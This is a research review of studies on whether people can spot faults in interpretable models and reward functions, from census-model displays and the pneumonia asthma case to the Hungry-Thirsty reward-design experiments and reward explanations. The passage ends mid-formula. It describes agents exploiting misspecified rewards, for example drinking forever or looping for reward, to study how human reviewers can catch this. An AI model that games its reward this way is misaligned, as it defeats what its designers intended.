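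### Data scientists who explained faults away

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave eleven data scientists at a large technology company models that used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six used a generalised additive model, which shows each feature's effect on the prediction as a curve. The other five used a more complex model with SHAP, a tool that estimates how much each feature contributed to a given prediction.

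A feature's SHAP score is the average change in the expected prediction when that feature is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the features one at a time. The score therefore depends on which other features are included. Suppose education adds 6 to a prediction and has no connection with the other features. If an engineer includes the education column twice, each copy can receive a score of 3, so education looks half as important. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows that a duplicate can change the scores even when the model's predictions stay the same on all realistic data.

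Kaur and colleagues built that problem and five others into the exercise, choosing them from interviews about data scientists' everyday work.

| Problem | Found by (out of 11) |
|---|---|
| The model learned from 1994 data and might not suit the present | 10 |
| Twenty misclassified cases are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| For 10% of high earners, the age had been replaced with the average, 38 | 4 |
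| Two features recorded the same information about education | 3 |
| Working hours fell into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| Three names for federal employment counted as separate categories | 1 |

Participants found two or three of the six problems on average. The two that most people found were general points about data that an experienced person could raise without studying the display. The other four were faults planted in particular features, and participants found them in 11 of 44 cases (25%). The scoring was generous, since the researchers asked about each affected feature and credited any sign of confusion or suspicion. They did not include a sound version of the model, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

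Some participants noticed a fault but found a reason to accept it. One saw the spike in predicted income at age 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test, saw that its result for age matched SHAP's, and concluded that nothing was wrong. The test used the same corrupted data, so the match was little evidence that the model was sound. Participants rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

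Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw scrambled charts, in which the names of the least important features appeared beside the largest importance scores. These people had less confidence in the model but were no less willing to deploy it, and few people in any group voiced suspicion. About two-thirds of all respondents rated the model ready for use. Fewer than 2% could accurately explain what the score on the feature curves or SHAP plots meant.

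People with more machine-learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. But the relationship was loose. One respondent with two months' experience worried about the spike in the late thirties, while another with four years' experience saw no warning signs in scrambled charts.

### Faults that people did find

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, recreated the fault with age 38 and got better results from people without specialist training. They split 80 Mechanical Turk workers into four equal groups, which saw scores from an additive model, SHAP scores, LIME scores or only the model's predictions. LIME fits a simple formula to imitate a complex model near one case. For each question, participants looked at plots covering 1,000 people and judged whether the model's training data contained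 the fault. They answered 15 practice questions, with feedback after every five, and then 15 test questions without feedback.

The researchers also trained an algorithm on the same information to find out how much a perfect reader could learn from each display. In a separate experiment, another 80 workers judged whether raising one feature would raise the model's output.

| Display | People detecting the fault | Algorithm detecting the fault | People predicting the effect of a change |
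|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 67.4% | 100% | 41.4% |
| Additive model | 64.4% | 100% | 45.7% |
| LIME | 48.0% | 75.9% | 69.4% |
| Predictions only | 40.7% | 67.3% | 48.6% |

The SHAP and additive-model groups both detected the fault significantly more often than the other two, a modest success for readable displays. An accuracy of 64.4% is just under ten right answers out of fifteen, and guessing would yield seven or eight if half the models were faulty. The algorithm's results show that the plots contained enough information to answer every question correctly. The group that saw only predictions scored below 50%, so part of the gap may exist because people in that group learned a misleading pattern during practice.

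The last column reverses the order. SHAP and additive-model scores helped people detect the fault but not predict the effect of a change, while LIME helped them predict the effect but not detect the fault. A SHAP or additive-model score shows how far a person's age, for example, raises or lowers the prediction compared with the average, but not which way the curve slopes at that age. If predicted income peaks at 50, a 55-year-old can have a high positive score for age even though getting older would lower the prediction. LIME's local formula does give the slope. People can therefore need different displays for detecting a fault and predicting the effect of a change, even with the same kind of model.

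The best case for readable terms is a medical example. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) fitted an additive model to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients to predict who would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The model had 56 terms, one for each of 46 features and ten for pairs of features. One term lowered the predicted risk of death for patients with a history of asthma.

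The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent asthmatics home, where they would have been in much more danger. Testing the model's accuracy on past patients would not have exposed the problem, because those patients had received the treatment. A reader with some medical knowledge could see at once that the asthma term had the wrong sign for deciding admissions. Caruana and colleagues could then set the term to zero or redraw it.

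They already knew about the asthma pattern, however, because a system that learned readable rules had found it in pneumonia data in the 1990s. The researchers on that earlier project assumed that their more accurate neural networks had learned it too, and decided against using the networks on patients because they could not tell what else might be wrong. The additive model did raise new suspicions, since a history of chest pain and chronic lung disease also appeared to lower the risk. Caruana writes in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a 2017 conference abstract published by AAAS, that the team recognised the chest-pain problem only when they saw the readable model.

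The curve for heart rate was also odd, with no difference in risk between 40 and 120 beats per minute. Caruana and colleagues checked the data and found that no patient had a recorded value in that range. Whoever compiled the data had apparently entered every normal heart rate as zero.

This was a demonstration by the people who built the model, with no planted faults, so it doesn't provide a hit rate or false-alarm rate, and the number of faults the team missed is unknown. The suspicions about chest pain and lung disease had not yet been investigated when the team published.

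The form of the display also matters. Chang, Caruana and Goldenberg (2021), in *NODE-GAM*, fitted several additive models to intensive-care records and found a sharp drop in risk where a measure of blood oxygen equalled 332. That was the average value, which they had used to fill in missing measurements. Doctors often skip the test for healthier patients, so many low-risk patients were recorded at exactly 332, the same kind of fault as the one with age 38. Three of the models showed the drop, but a fourth, which used smooth curves, had only a broad dip between 300 and 600. A single weight would show even less, because it can only describe a straight line. Reviewers of a weighted sum therefore cannot find this kind of fault from the weights.

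### What separated the successes from the failures

The asthma term in the pneumonia model looks wrong only to someone who knows that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Kaur's participants knew machine learning, but most were unfamiliar with the census data. Knowledge also did not help people who failed to apply it. The Mechanical Turk workers who saw no model gave lower prices for the one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which suggests that the workers could tell a third bathroom adds little. Those who saw the formula made less use of what they knew.

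A short list lets people examine every term, but they may still miss the bad one. People predicted the apartment model's output better when it had two coefficients than when it had eight, but seeing even two made them worse at correcting its mistakes. Caruana and colleagues could discuss most of the important terms in a 56-term model. In their hospital readmission model, which had more than 4,000 terms, they examined only the six largest contributions to risk for each of three patients. For long lists, they suggest sorting terms by importance, for instance by the largest effect a term can have on any one patient, which would at least keep a rare but dangerous term near the top.

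The evidence is strongest for telling people what to look for, because Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues randomly assigned a warning message and it improved corrections. The results for the age fault are consistent with this. Only four of eleven data scientists raised the fault when they had to think of it themselves, while online workers who had practised on examples of it did better than those with less informative displays. These results are not directly comparable, because the data scientists answered an open question and the workers chose between two answers.

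People can warn reviewers about a specific fault only if they already know about it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to flag unusual cases automatically, though they did not test this. Their suggestion would be harder to apply to a reward function that people review before training a policy on it. The equivalent of the three-bathroom apartment in their study is some strange behaviour that earns a high reward, and there may be no examples of it to flag until a policy has learned it.

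## How well reinforcement learning experts judge reward weights

Two studies have tested practitioners of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains policies on rewards. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 30 practitioners to write a reward function. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 to choose the better of two reward functions. Both studies used a small task called Hungry-Thirsty, in which the reward function consists of four numbers.

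### Four numbers for an agent that eats and drinks

Hungry-Thirsty takes place on a grid of 4 × 4 or 6 × 6 squares, with walls between some of them. Food is in one randomly chosen corner and water in another. A simulated agent has 200 steps, and in each it can move one square, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it has just eaten. It can eat only on the food square, and only when it is not thirsty. After the agent drinks, it has a 10% chance at each step of becoming thirsty again, and it then stays thirsty until it drinks at the water.

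The goal is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger. Under a good policy, the agent drinks, walks to the food, eats until it is thirsty again, and walks back to the water.

The reward depends only on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty. The table shows a reward function that simply counts the goal, next to one written by an expert the study labels P25.

| State | Goal-only reward | P25's reward |
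|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1.0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1.0 |

These numbers should be easier to judge than the weights of most structured reward models. The agent is always in exactly one of the four states, so components can't overlap, and each number is the full reward for a step in that state. Each component also measures exactly what its name describes.

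### Thirty experts write a reward function

The experts came from four American research universities. Seventeen were PhD students, seven were advanced undergraduates, five were master's students and one was a postdoctoral researcher. Each had about 55 minutes to choose the four numbers, a training algorithm and its settings. They had to train at least three agents, and they could watch those agents and study graphs of their progress before submitting their best attempt. The people who made the ten best agents would each get a $10 bonus. The first 12 participants worked on the larger grid. After seeing them struggle, Booth and colleagues gave the other 18 the smaller one.

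The researchers then computed the best policy for each submitted reward function and compared it with the best policy for the goal-only reward. They counted the function as valid if both policies avoided hunger equally well. Because they computed the best policies directly, an unlucky training run could not count against an expert.

Of the 30 functions, 25 (83%) were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 (47%) were valid when they were in opposite corners. In the opposite-corner case, the share of valid functions was lower on the larger grid (4 of 12) than on the smaller one (10 of 18).

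Watching trained agents did not prevent these errors, perhaps partly because the experts saw too few cases. For each new agent, the computer placed the food and water in two random corners, which are opposite each other a third of the time. Someone who trained three agents therefore had a (2/3)³, or about 30%, chance of never seeing the hard case, where the corners are opposite.

About half of the experts pointed out an error in their own reward function at least once before changing it. One, P5, realised that a heavy penalty for being hungry and thirsty was deterring the agent from making trips, because it would incur the penalty on the way back to the water.

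Some changes made the results worse. P20 tried the weights [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], listed in the same order as in the table, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100]. With a standard training algorithm, the first function produced about 28 steps without hunger per run, averaged over training, and the second only 0.2. Dividing the second set by 100 gives [−0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1], which is close to the first. The second function therefore probably did worse because of the size of its reward weights, which can disrupt neural network training even when the ranking of policies barely changes.

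A reviewer may also need to know the training settings, because the same weights can lead to different behavior under different settings. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions with a discount factor of 0.99 and again with 0.8. The two rankings of the functions had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. For example, the function [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] led to between 2 and 10 steps without hunger per run with a discount factor of 0.99, but between 43 and 51 with 0.8.

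### Why P25's agent would never leave the water

An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking is hungry but not thirsty, so P25's function gives it 0.3 per step. The rough calculation below compares this reward with what the policy P25 wanted would earn when food and water are nine steps apart, the greatest distance on the smaller grid.

Suppose the agent leaves the water, turns back as soon as it becomes thirsty, and eats until then if it reaches the food. The probability that it is still not thirsty after n steps is 0.9ⁿ, so it reaches the food in time on only 0.9⁹, or 39%, of trips. The average length of each stage is a sum of such probabilities:

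steps towards the food before thirst: 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁹ = 5.5

steps eating before thirst: 0.9¹⁰ + 0.9¹¹ + … = 3.5

steps back to the water: 1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9⁸ = 6.1

The agent becomes thirsty while hungry on 61% of trips, for a reward of −1, and just after eating on the other 39%, for −0.35. The average reward is −0.75.

| Stage of the trip | Average steps | Reward per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
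| Walking to the food | 5.5 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Eating | 3.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| Becoming thirsty | 1 | −0.75 | −0.7 |
| Walking back thirsty | 6.1 | −1.0 | −6.1 |
| Drinking | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Whole trip | 17.1 | −0.08 | −1.4 |

The trip averages −0.08 per step, well below the 0.3 for staying at the water. This approximation ignores discounting and the 200-step limit, and it assumes that an agent which keeps drinking never gets thirsty. If it could get thirsty there too, one step in ten would earn −1, and the average for drinking would drop to 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.17, still higher than the trip's average. Booth and colleagues computed the best policy and also found that it is to drink forever.

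The approximation also gives the right answers for another expert, P23, who submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0]. Drinking forever earns 0.5 per step. Trips earn about 0.62 per step when food and water are three steps apart, the shortest distance on the smaller grid, but only 0.39 when they are nine steps apart. The researchers found this function valid for adjacent corners and invalid for opposite ones. Whether the function is faulty therefore depends on the distance, which is not part of the function.

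A reviewer could also spot the suspicious 0.3 in P25's function and still not fix the function. Replacing the 0.3 with 0 lowers the reward for drinking to 0, but it also lowers the average reward for a nine-step trip to about −0.20. The agent would still stay at the water because the −1 for walking back thirsty makes the trip worse than staying, which is the problem P5 noticed.

### Judging states one at a time

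P25 explained the numbers by ranking the four states. Being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, so it got 1, and being both was worst, so it got −1. Being hungry but not thirsty came second, because P25 thought it better to be free of thirst than of hunger.

This is a reasonable judgement about the agent's situation, because an agent that isn't thirsty can eat as soon as it reaches the food, while a thirsty one must drink first. But training maximises the sum of rewards over the whole run. An agent can stay in P25's second-best state for all 200 steps, while reaching the best state requires a long walk that may fail.

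Booth and colleagues asked the experts to think aloud and sorted their statements into themes. Of the experts, 83% weighed how good each state was, while only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate or that the agent might visit some states more often than others. The researchers consider this neglect of accumulation the main cause of the invalid functions.

The link is not strict. If 25 of the 30 experts ranked states and 14 wrote functions that were valid even in the hard case, at least nine did both. P23 warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty could lead the agent to collect it at the water instead of looking for food, but did not know how large a reward was too large and submitted a function that gave 0.5 for that state.

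Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, give a simpler case. An agent has to reach a goal square on a grid as fast as possible, and the designer gives it 1 for each move towards the goal and 0 for any other move. Each reward is a fair rating of its move, but an agent that steps towards the goal and back again forever collects more reward than one that arrives. A reward of −1 for every step until the goal works, even though it penalises the right moves, because the return is then the negative of the travel time. Knox recommends designing rewards so that people can interpret the return, as they can here, and asks whether the word "reward" itself misleads designers.

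People without technical training make the same mistake. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked 39 online participants to train cartoon dogs to reach a house by a path without stepping into a garden. Participants responded to individual moves with feedback ranging from an uncomfortable shock (−1) to treats (+1). The researchers added up the feedback along a loop that followed the path towards the house and returned to the start through the garden. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 participants, so a dog that only maximised its reward could have kept repeating the loop.

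Some participants praised each move that was correct for the task. Others praised any move that stayed on the path, even if it led away from the house. Yet when the researchers asked whether a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing, 92% said yes. These people could compare totals when asked, but apparently did not do so when choosing rewards. The result also suggests they meant their rewards as comments on what the dog had just done. A dog that understood them that way would have learned the right route.

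A reviewer may read the numbers in the same way. P25's list looks sensible as a ranking of states, so a second expert with the same habit would have little reason to object. Adding up the reward for a few trajectories would reveal the error, but few practitioners seem to do this. In a separate survey, Booth and colleagues asked 24 practitioners how they had evaluated their most recent reward function during trial and error. Eighteen had watched agents after training, and only two had scored example trajectories.

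### Choosing the better of two reward functions

Muslimani and colleagues gave their participants a narrower task. All 11 had done research in reinforcement learning, and three had used it professionally. They first learned the rules of Hungry-Thirsty, took a quiz and played the game. They then watched video clips of 12 trajectories, ranked by quality. The participants believed that an expert on the task had made the ranking, but the researchers had made it by counting the steps without hunger.

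In each round, participants saw two reward functions and chose the one that better matched the expert's preferences. To determine which was better, the researchers trained agents on both, using three algorithms and a range of settings, and counted the steps the resulting policies spent without hunger. Each participant made four choices in each of three conditions. In the first condition, they had only the reward functions and the ranked clips.

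In that condition, participants picked the better function 65% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Six of the 11 did no better than chance.

One of the pairs shows how little a ranking of states can reveal:

| Function | Hungry and thirsty | Hungry only | Thirsty only | Neither | Steps without hunger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | −5 | 0 | 3.25 | 5 | 31.6 |
| Worse | −5 | 1.5 | 3.25 | 5 | 1.2 |

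Both reward functions rank the four states in the same order and differ in one number. But the worse one gives the agent a reward of 1.5 for each step it spends hungry at the water, and agents trained on it hardly ever ate.

In all 12 pairs, the better function had the lower reward for being hungry but not thirsty. In 11 of them, this reward was positive in the worse function and zero or negative in the better one. A participant who never chose a function that rewarded the agent for waiting at the water would have got those 11 right. One weight was therefore enough to choose correctly, but many of the experts didn't know which weight mattered.

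Participants took about twice as long on average with only the reward functions as they did with a single extra number to help them, although the difference was not statistically significant. Six of them spent longer without the number and still made worse choices than with it. Three others got all four choices right without it, though one of them, P2, wrote that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess" the outcome.

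### A score for agreement with a person's preferences

The extra number is the trajectory alignment coefficient. It measures how closely a reward function's ranking of trajectories matches a person's. For each pair of trajectories that the person has compared, the reward function prefers the one with the higher return. If P is the number of pairs on which person and reward function agree and Q the number on which they disagree, the coefficient is

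σ = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)].

X₀ counts the pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y₀ counts those tied only in the person's ranking. A score of 1 means the two rankings agree completely, and −1 means they are exactly opposite.

Muslimani and colleagues illustrate it with a driving reward that gives a return of 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. These numbers put the three outcomes in the right order. The fourth option is a gamble, with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash. Its expected return is

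0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4.

The reward function therefore ranks the options as success (10), gamble (4), parked (0) and crash (−50). Most people would rather stay parked than accept a 10% chance of crashing, so they would swap the middle two. Four options make six pairs. Person and reward function agree on five and disagree on one, and there are no ties, so

σ = (5 − 1) / √(6 × 6) = 4/6 ≈ 0.67.

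The coefficient counts every disagreement equally. The single mismatch here is serious, because an agent that can only gamble or stay parked would gamble, but a trivial mismatch would also give 0.67. One advantage of the coefficient is that potential-based terms, which can make a sound reward look strange, don't change it if the trajectories share a starting state.

Participants chose correctly 93% of the time when they saw the coefficient for both reward functions, and 95% of the time when they also saw a plot showing where the two rankings differed. Both improvements over the 65% were statistically significant. Participants also rated their mental workload lower, at 1.96 out of 7 with the coefficient and 1.83 with the plot added, compared with 3.19 without either.

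This improvement is weak evidence of how well the experts can read weights, because a participant could ignore the weights and pick the function with the higher coefficient. It shows that most of these experts were able to use a good summary of how a reward function ranks behaviour, though some complained that the coefficient alone gave them too little information.

The researchers also gave the coefficient an advantage by calculating it from a perfect ranking. A real expert might rank some trajectories wrongly, and would need time to rank them, which the study did not count. Muslimani and colleagues found that coefficients based on 12 trajectories had an average correlation of 0.83 with those based on 1,200, but in a larger task such a small sample might not include the behaviour that exposes a fault.

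### What four choices per person can show

Someone guessing on all four choices has a 1 in 16 chance of getting them all right and an 11 in 16 (69%) chance of getting two or fewer right. Among 11 guessers, we would therefore expect seven or eight to score no better than chance, not far from the six in the study.

Such a short test also mislabels skilled people. A reviewer who could pick the better function 75% of the time would still get two or fewer right in 26% of tests. So although 55% of participants did no better than chance, some of them may have had some ability.

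The perfect scores are harder to explain by luck. Eleven people guessing would produce three or more perfect scores only about 3% of the time. The average of 65% corresponds to 28 or 29 correct answers out of 44, and guessers would get at least 28 about 5% of the time. So the group probably had some skill, which may have been concentrated in a few people. The eight people without perfect scores averaged about 52%. But removing the top scorers lowers any group's average, so this doesn't prove that the other eight were guessing.

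Even these odds assume that the choices were independent, which they weren't. One poor function, [−0.05, 0.2, 1.0, 1.0], appeared in four of the 12 pairs, and another appeared in four more. A participant who misjudged one of these might have repeated the error.

The choice of pairs probably made the test harder. Muslimani and colleagues looked for reward functions that differed in scale or range and ranked states by their immediate reward. Most came from the experts in the earlier study, and the rest were rescaled or shifted versions. The pairs therefore concentrated on one kind of fault, which the earlier experts had been prone to make. Practitioners might do better on other kinds of fault, such as a reversed sign.

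Even agents trained on the better function in each pair averaged only 30 to 52 steps without hunger, while the best policy for the task spends about 96. In one pair the averages were 39 and 31, a small gap given how widely results varied between agents. Participants who preferred the worse function in that pair made a less serious mistake than those who preferred a function whose agents almost never ate.

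### Writing, choosing and reviewing

Neither study asked people to judge whether a single reward function was wrong. Writing one requires finding four numbers that work, but a person who can't do that might still recognise a bad set. The 53% of experts who submitted functions that failed with opposite corners had approved their own work, but under time pressure and perhaps without looking for faults.

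In one respect choosing is easier than reviewing, because participants know that one function is better and can compare the two. A common model of such judgements shows how much this could help. Suppose people form an impression of each function's quality, and these impressions follow normal distributions with the same spread for sound and faulty functions. If the averages lie d standard deviations apart, the expected accuracy is

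choosing between two: Φ(d/√2)

judging one at a time: Φ(d/2),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The second formula assumes equal numbers of sound and faulty functions and no bias towards flagging or passing. An accuracy of 65% in choosing implies d ≈ 0.54, which gives an accuracy of 61% in judging one at a time. The model may not describe these experts well, and a study of choices cannot reveal their false-alarm rate. In a later paper, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, name the restriction to choosing between two finished functions as a limitation of the earlier work, and have practitioners tune eight weights for a simulated lunar lander instead.

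The weights in both Hungry-Thirsty studies also came from people. Errors in such weights seemed reasonable to whoever wrote them, so other people may find them unusually hard to notice. Errors in learned weights come from the data and the fitting method. Some may look absurd and be easy to flag, while others may be hard to spot because the components are correlated, which is not a problem with Hungry-Thirsty's four separate states. Learned models can also have dozens of components, and a single rule about one of them is unlikely to settle every case.

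However, the mistake most of the experts made cannot arise in the same form when a chatbot receives one score for a complete answer, because no rewards accumulate and the reward should rank answers by how good they are. The results apply more directly to robots, game-playing agents and language-model agents that collect rewards over many steps.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have given reviewers learned reward weights with a planted error and counted how many found it. The closest is *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026). In it, a robot arm learned a weighted sum of four features for carrying a mug across a table: keeping the mug upright, staying low, and keeping away from a laptop and from people. The researchers designed the initial demonstrations to convey too little about one feature to determine its weight well. Twelve participants, who knew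 all four aims, then gave new demonstrations to correct the robot.

When the robot named the feature it was uncertain about, the new demonstrations improved the learned reward. When participants watched the robot act on its faulty reward, their demonstrations made the learned reward slightly worse on average, and did no better than demonstrations given with no information. The participants never saw the weights. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) also deals with a reward that leaves one feature underspecified. People in that paper answer questions about which behaviour they prefer, and they do not review the weights either.

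## Whether reviewers do better when they see the behaviour a reward produces

Reviewers who can't tell from a list of weights what behaviour a reward will produce could instead watch and judge the behaviour of a policy planned or trained on that reward. Several studies have compared this with showing people the reward's components and weights, or have combined the two, mostly in small navigation, driving and robot tasks.

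### Four tests of understanding

Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, distinguish feature-space explanations, which describe a reward's components and weights, from policy-space explanations, which show the behaviour it favours. They propose an experiment to compare the two and four tests of how well a person has understood a reward.

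| Test | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Free response | Describes the reward in their own words |
| Choosing components | Picks out the components that matter to the reward |
| Choosing trajectories | Picks the trajectory that the reward rates higher |
| Best demonstration | Performs the task in the way that earns the most reward |

Choosing components tests whether people know what is in the reward. Choosing trajectories and giving a demonstration test whether they can predict what it favours. The score for a demonstration is

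1 − [R(best) − R(person)] / [R(best) − R(worst)],

where R is the return under the reward in question. If the best route earns 3, the worst earns −2 and the person's route earns 2, the score is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

The tests measure whether people understand a reward, not whether they can judge if it is right. Understanding comes first because a person who has misunderstood a reward can't reliably compare it with what users want.

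### Direct information worked best

In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), Sanneman and Shah found that giving people the reward information directly was effective whether the reward had few components or many. Among the other techniques, abstractions, which group related components together, supported understanding best. This is good evidence for readable components, since people learned more from a description of the reward than from less direct explanations.

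Part of the advantage may come from the tests, because people who have just read the components can answer questions about them from memory, while people who have watched a robot must infer the components from its behaviour.

As the number of reward components grew, understanding fell and workload rose. Workload was also higher with complete or nearly complete information. For complex rewards, people who saw abstractions reported less workload and rated the explanations more favourably. A reviewer facing the 89 weighted items in the model built from Anthropic's constitution would probably have a heavy workload and a poor grasp of the whole.

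Sanneman's doctoral thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023), gives further evidence that knowing what a reward contains differs from knowing what behaviour it produces. Sanneman tested four measures of how closely a person's reward matches a robot's, and used factor analysis to find which measures rise and fall together. They formed two groups, one for agreement about components and weights and the other for agreement about behaviour, so a person can score well on one group and badly on the other.

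### How much detail to show

An abstraction saves effort by omitting information, so its value depends on what it omits. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, measured this with two quantities. Complexity is the number of bits the explanation keeps about the original features, and distortion is the average squared error in guessing a reward from the explanation.

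For example, suppose four squares on a grid have rewards of 1, 0.8, −0.2 and −0.6, and an explanation shows only the average reward of each group of squares.

| Groups | Complexity | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| All four squares together | 0 bits | 0.448 |
| 1 with 0.8, and −0.2 with −0.6 | 1 bit | 0.025 |
| 1 with −0.6, and 0.8 with −0.2 | 1 bit | 0.445 |
| Every square separate | 2 bits | 0 |

Pairing similar squares removes almost all the error, while pairing dissimilar ones removes almost none, even though the two methods are equally complex.

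Sanneman and colleagues showed people groupings of this kind as heat maps with one to eight regions, in two experiments with 45 participants each after exclusions. The reward depended on a square's position in a five-by-five grid in one experiment, and on the colour of samples that participants collected along a route in the other. Some groupings followed the reward, while others followed something irrelevant, such as a square's column. Participants then ranked features by importance, demonstrated the best route and rated their workload.

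The table gives the correlations. A negative number in the first two columns means that people understood less as distortion rose.

| Reward | Distortion and ranking | Distortion and demonstration | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, random values | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Grid, falling with distance from one square | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Colours, changing smoothly | −0.47 | Not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
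| Colours, changing in jumps | −0.40 | Not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

When the researchers combined the two rewards in each experiment and allowed for differences between participants, workload rose significantly with complexity in both.

A better explanation improved people's rankings more reliably than it improved their demonstrations. In the grid task, the heat map covered the same squares that participants had to cross. In the colour task, they had to read a chart of colours and apply it to a separate grid, and a more accurate explanation did not significantly improve their routes. Luck made the results harder to interpret, because some people found the best route after seeing an explanation that contained no information. But the researchers also attribute the weaker results for demonstrations to the difficulty of turning a reward into a policy. A list of weights leaves even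 more of that work to the reader than a heat map does.

Abstractions can also hide errors from reviewers. Distortion is an average, so an explanation can score well even when it groups one badly wrong weight with sound ones. The study measured how well people learned the reward and included no planted errors, so it could not detect this problem.

### Combining components with behaviour

Reviewers can also see components and behaviour together. One method, reward decomposition, keeps a separate forecast of future reward for each component and shows the forecasts as bars beside each possible action. Suppose a car can overtake or wait. Overtaking has a forecast of +8 for progress and −3 for collisions, a total of 5. Waiting has +5 and −0.5, a total of 4.5, so the car overtakes. The bars show that overtaking earns 3 more points for progress than waiting but has six times the expected collision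 penalty. Neither a list of weights nor a video of the car overtaking would show this trade-off.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested such bars on 124 people without expertise in AI, who tried to understand an agent that played a simple strategy game. One group saw the reward bars, one saw saliency maps (images that highlight what the agent is attending to), one saw both and one saw neither. Only the group that saw both described the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither. The bars alone therefore produced no clear benefit, though they may still have had some effect.

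In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) ran two studies that combined reward decomposition with a summary of the agent's general strategy. They randomly assigned participants to see the decomposition or not, and also varied the kind of summary. Both methods significantly improved people's understanding of the agents. They point out that the agent uses the decomposition to make its decisions, whereas a saliency map is produced after training and may misrepresent how the agent decides.

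In both papers, the participants had to understand an agent, and nobody asked them whether its reward contained a mistake.

### Tuning eight weights for a lunar lander

In their 2026 study, Muslimani and colleagues asked people to correct weights as well as understand them. Eleven practitioners with master's degrees or doctorates tuned the reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft must land between two flags. The reward is a weighted sum of eight components, and its standard weights differ greatly in size, so giving every component the same weight works badly.

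One of the researchers acted as the expert, watching 148 pairs of video clips and choosing the better landing in each. Participants saw 15 of these pairs with the expert's choices, along with a description and pseudocode for each component. They could change the weights and rewatch the clips as often as they liked.

After every change, all participants saw the return that their weights gave to both clips in each pair. The five people in the control group could therefore check, pair by pair, whether their weights favoured the landing that the expert preferred. The other six also saw the trajectory alignment coefficient, which measures how well a reward's rankings agree with a person's.

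The researchers then trained five agents on each participant's final reward and tested them in 125 landings. A landing counted as a success if at least one leg touched the target pad.

| | Returns only | Returns and alignment score |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 5 | 6 |
| Average landing success | 20% | 63% |
| Standard error | 20 points | 18 points |
| Average number of adjustments | 50 | 44 |

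The difference in success was statistically significant in a one-sided test for improvement (p = 0.042). A two-sided test would roughly double the p-value. Participants with the score also reported about 30% less workload.

Results varied widely within both groups. The control group's five success rates had a mean of 20% and a standard error of 20 points, which is possible only if one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four rewards hardly ever worked. If one more person had succeeded, the control average would have been about 40%. Still, a randomly chosen member of the group with the score did better than a randomly chosen member of the control group 82% of the time, counting a tie as half.

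Feedback on individual trajectories is not always enough. Most people in the control group submitted a reward that failed, even though they could read every weight and see how each clip scored. The alignment score probably helped because changing one weight can correct some pairs while making others wrong, and the score shows immediately whether overall agreement has improved.

However, no participant saw a lander trained on their own weights. They scored existing clips of agents trained on various other rewards. A reward could rank all of those clips correctly and still encourage behaviour that none of them showed. The study therefore supports checking weights against examples of behaviour, but it doesn't show what people would have noticed by watching the behaviour their own rewards produced.

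### Choosing situations that expose a bad reward

In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) showed people the behaviour their own weights produced, and built a tool to choose the situations in which to show it. In their simulation, a car on a three-lane road has to merge into the left lane among two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward is a weighted sum of six components: speed, control effort (steering and acceleration), position in the lane, and closeness to other cars, to obstacles and to the edge of the road.

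The tool treats the designer's weights as evidence about the weights the designer really wants. Suppose an expert writes weights w̃ after looking at certain road layouts, and the car follows the path ξ when it plans with those weights. The tool assumes that

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β · R_w(ξ)),

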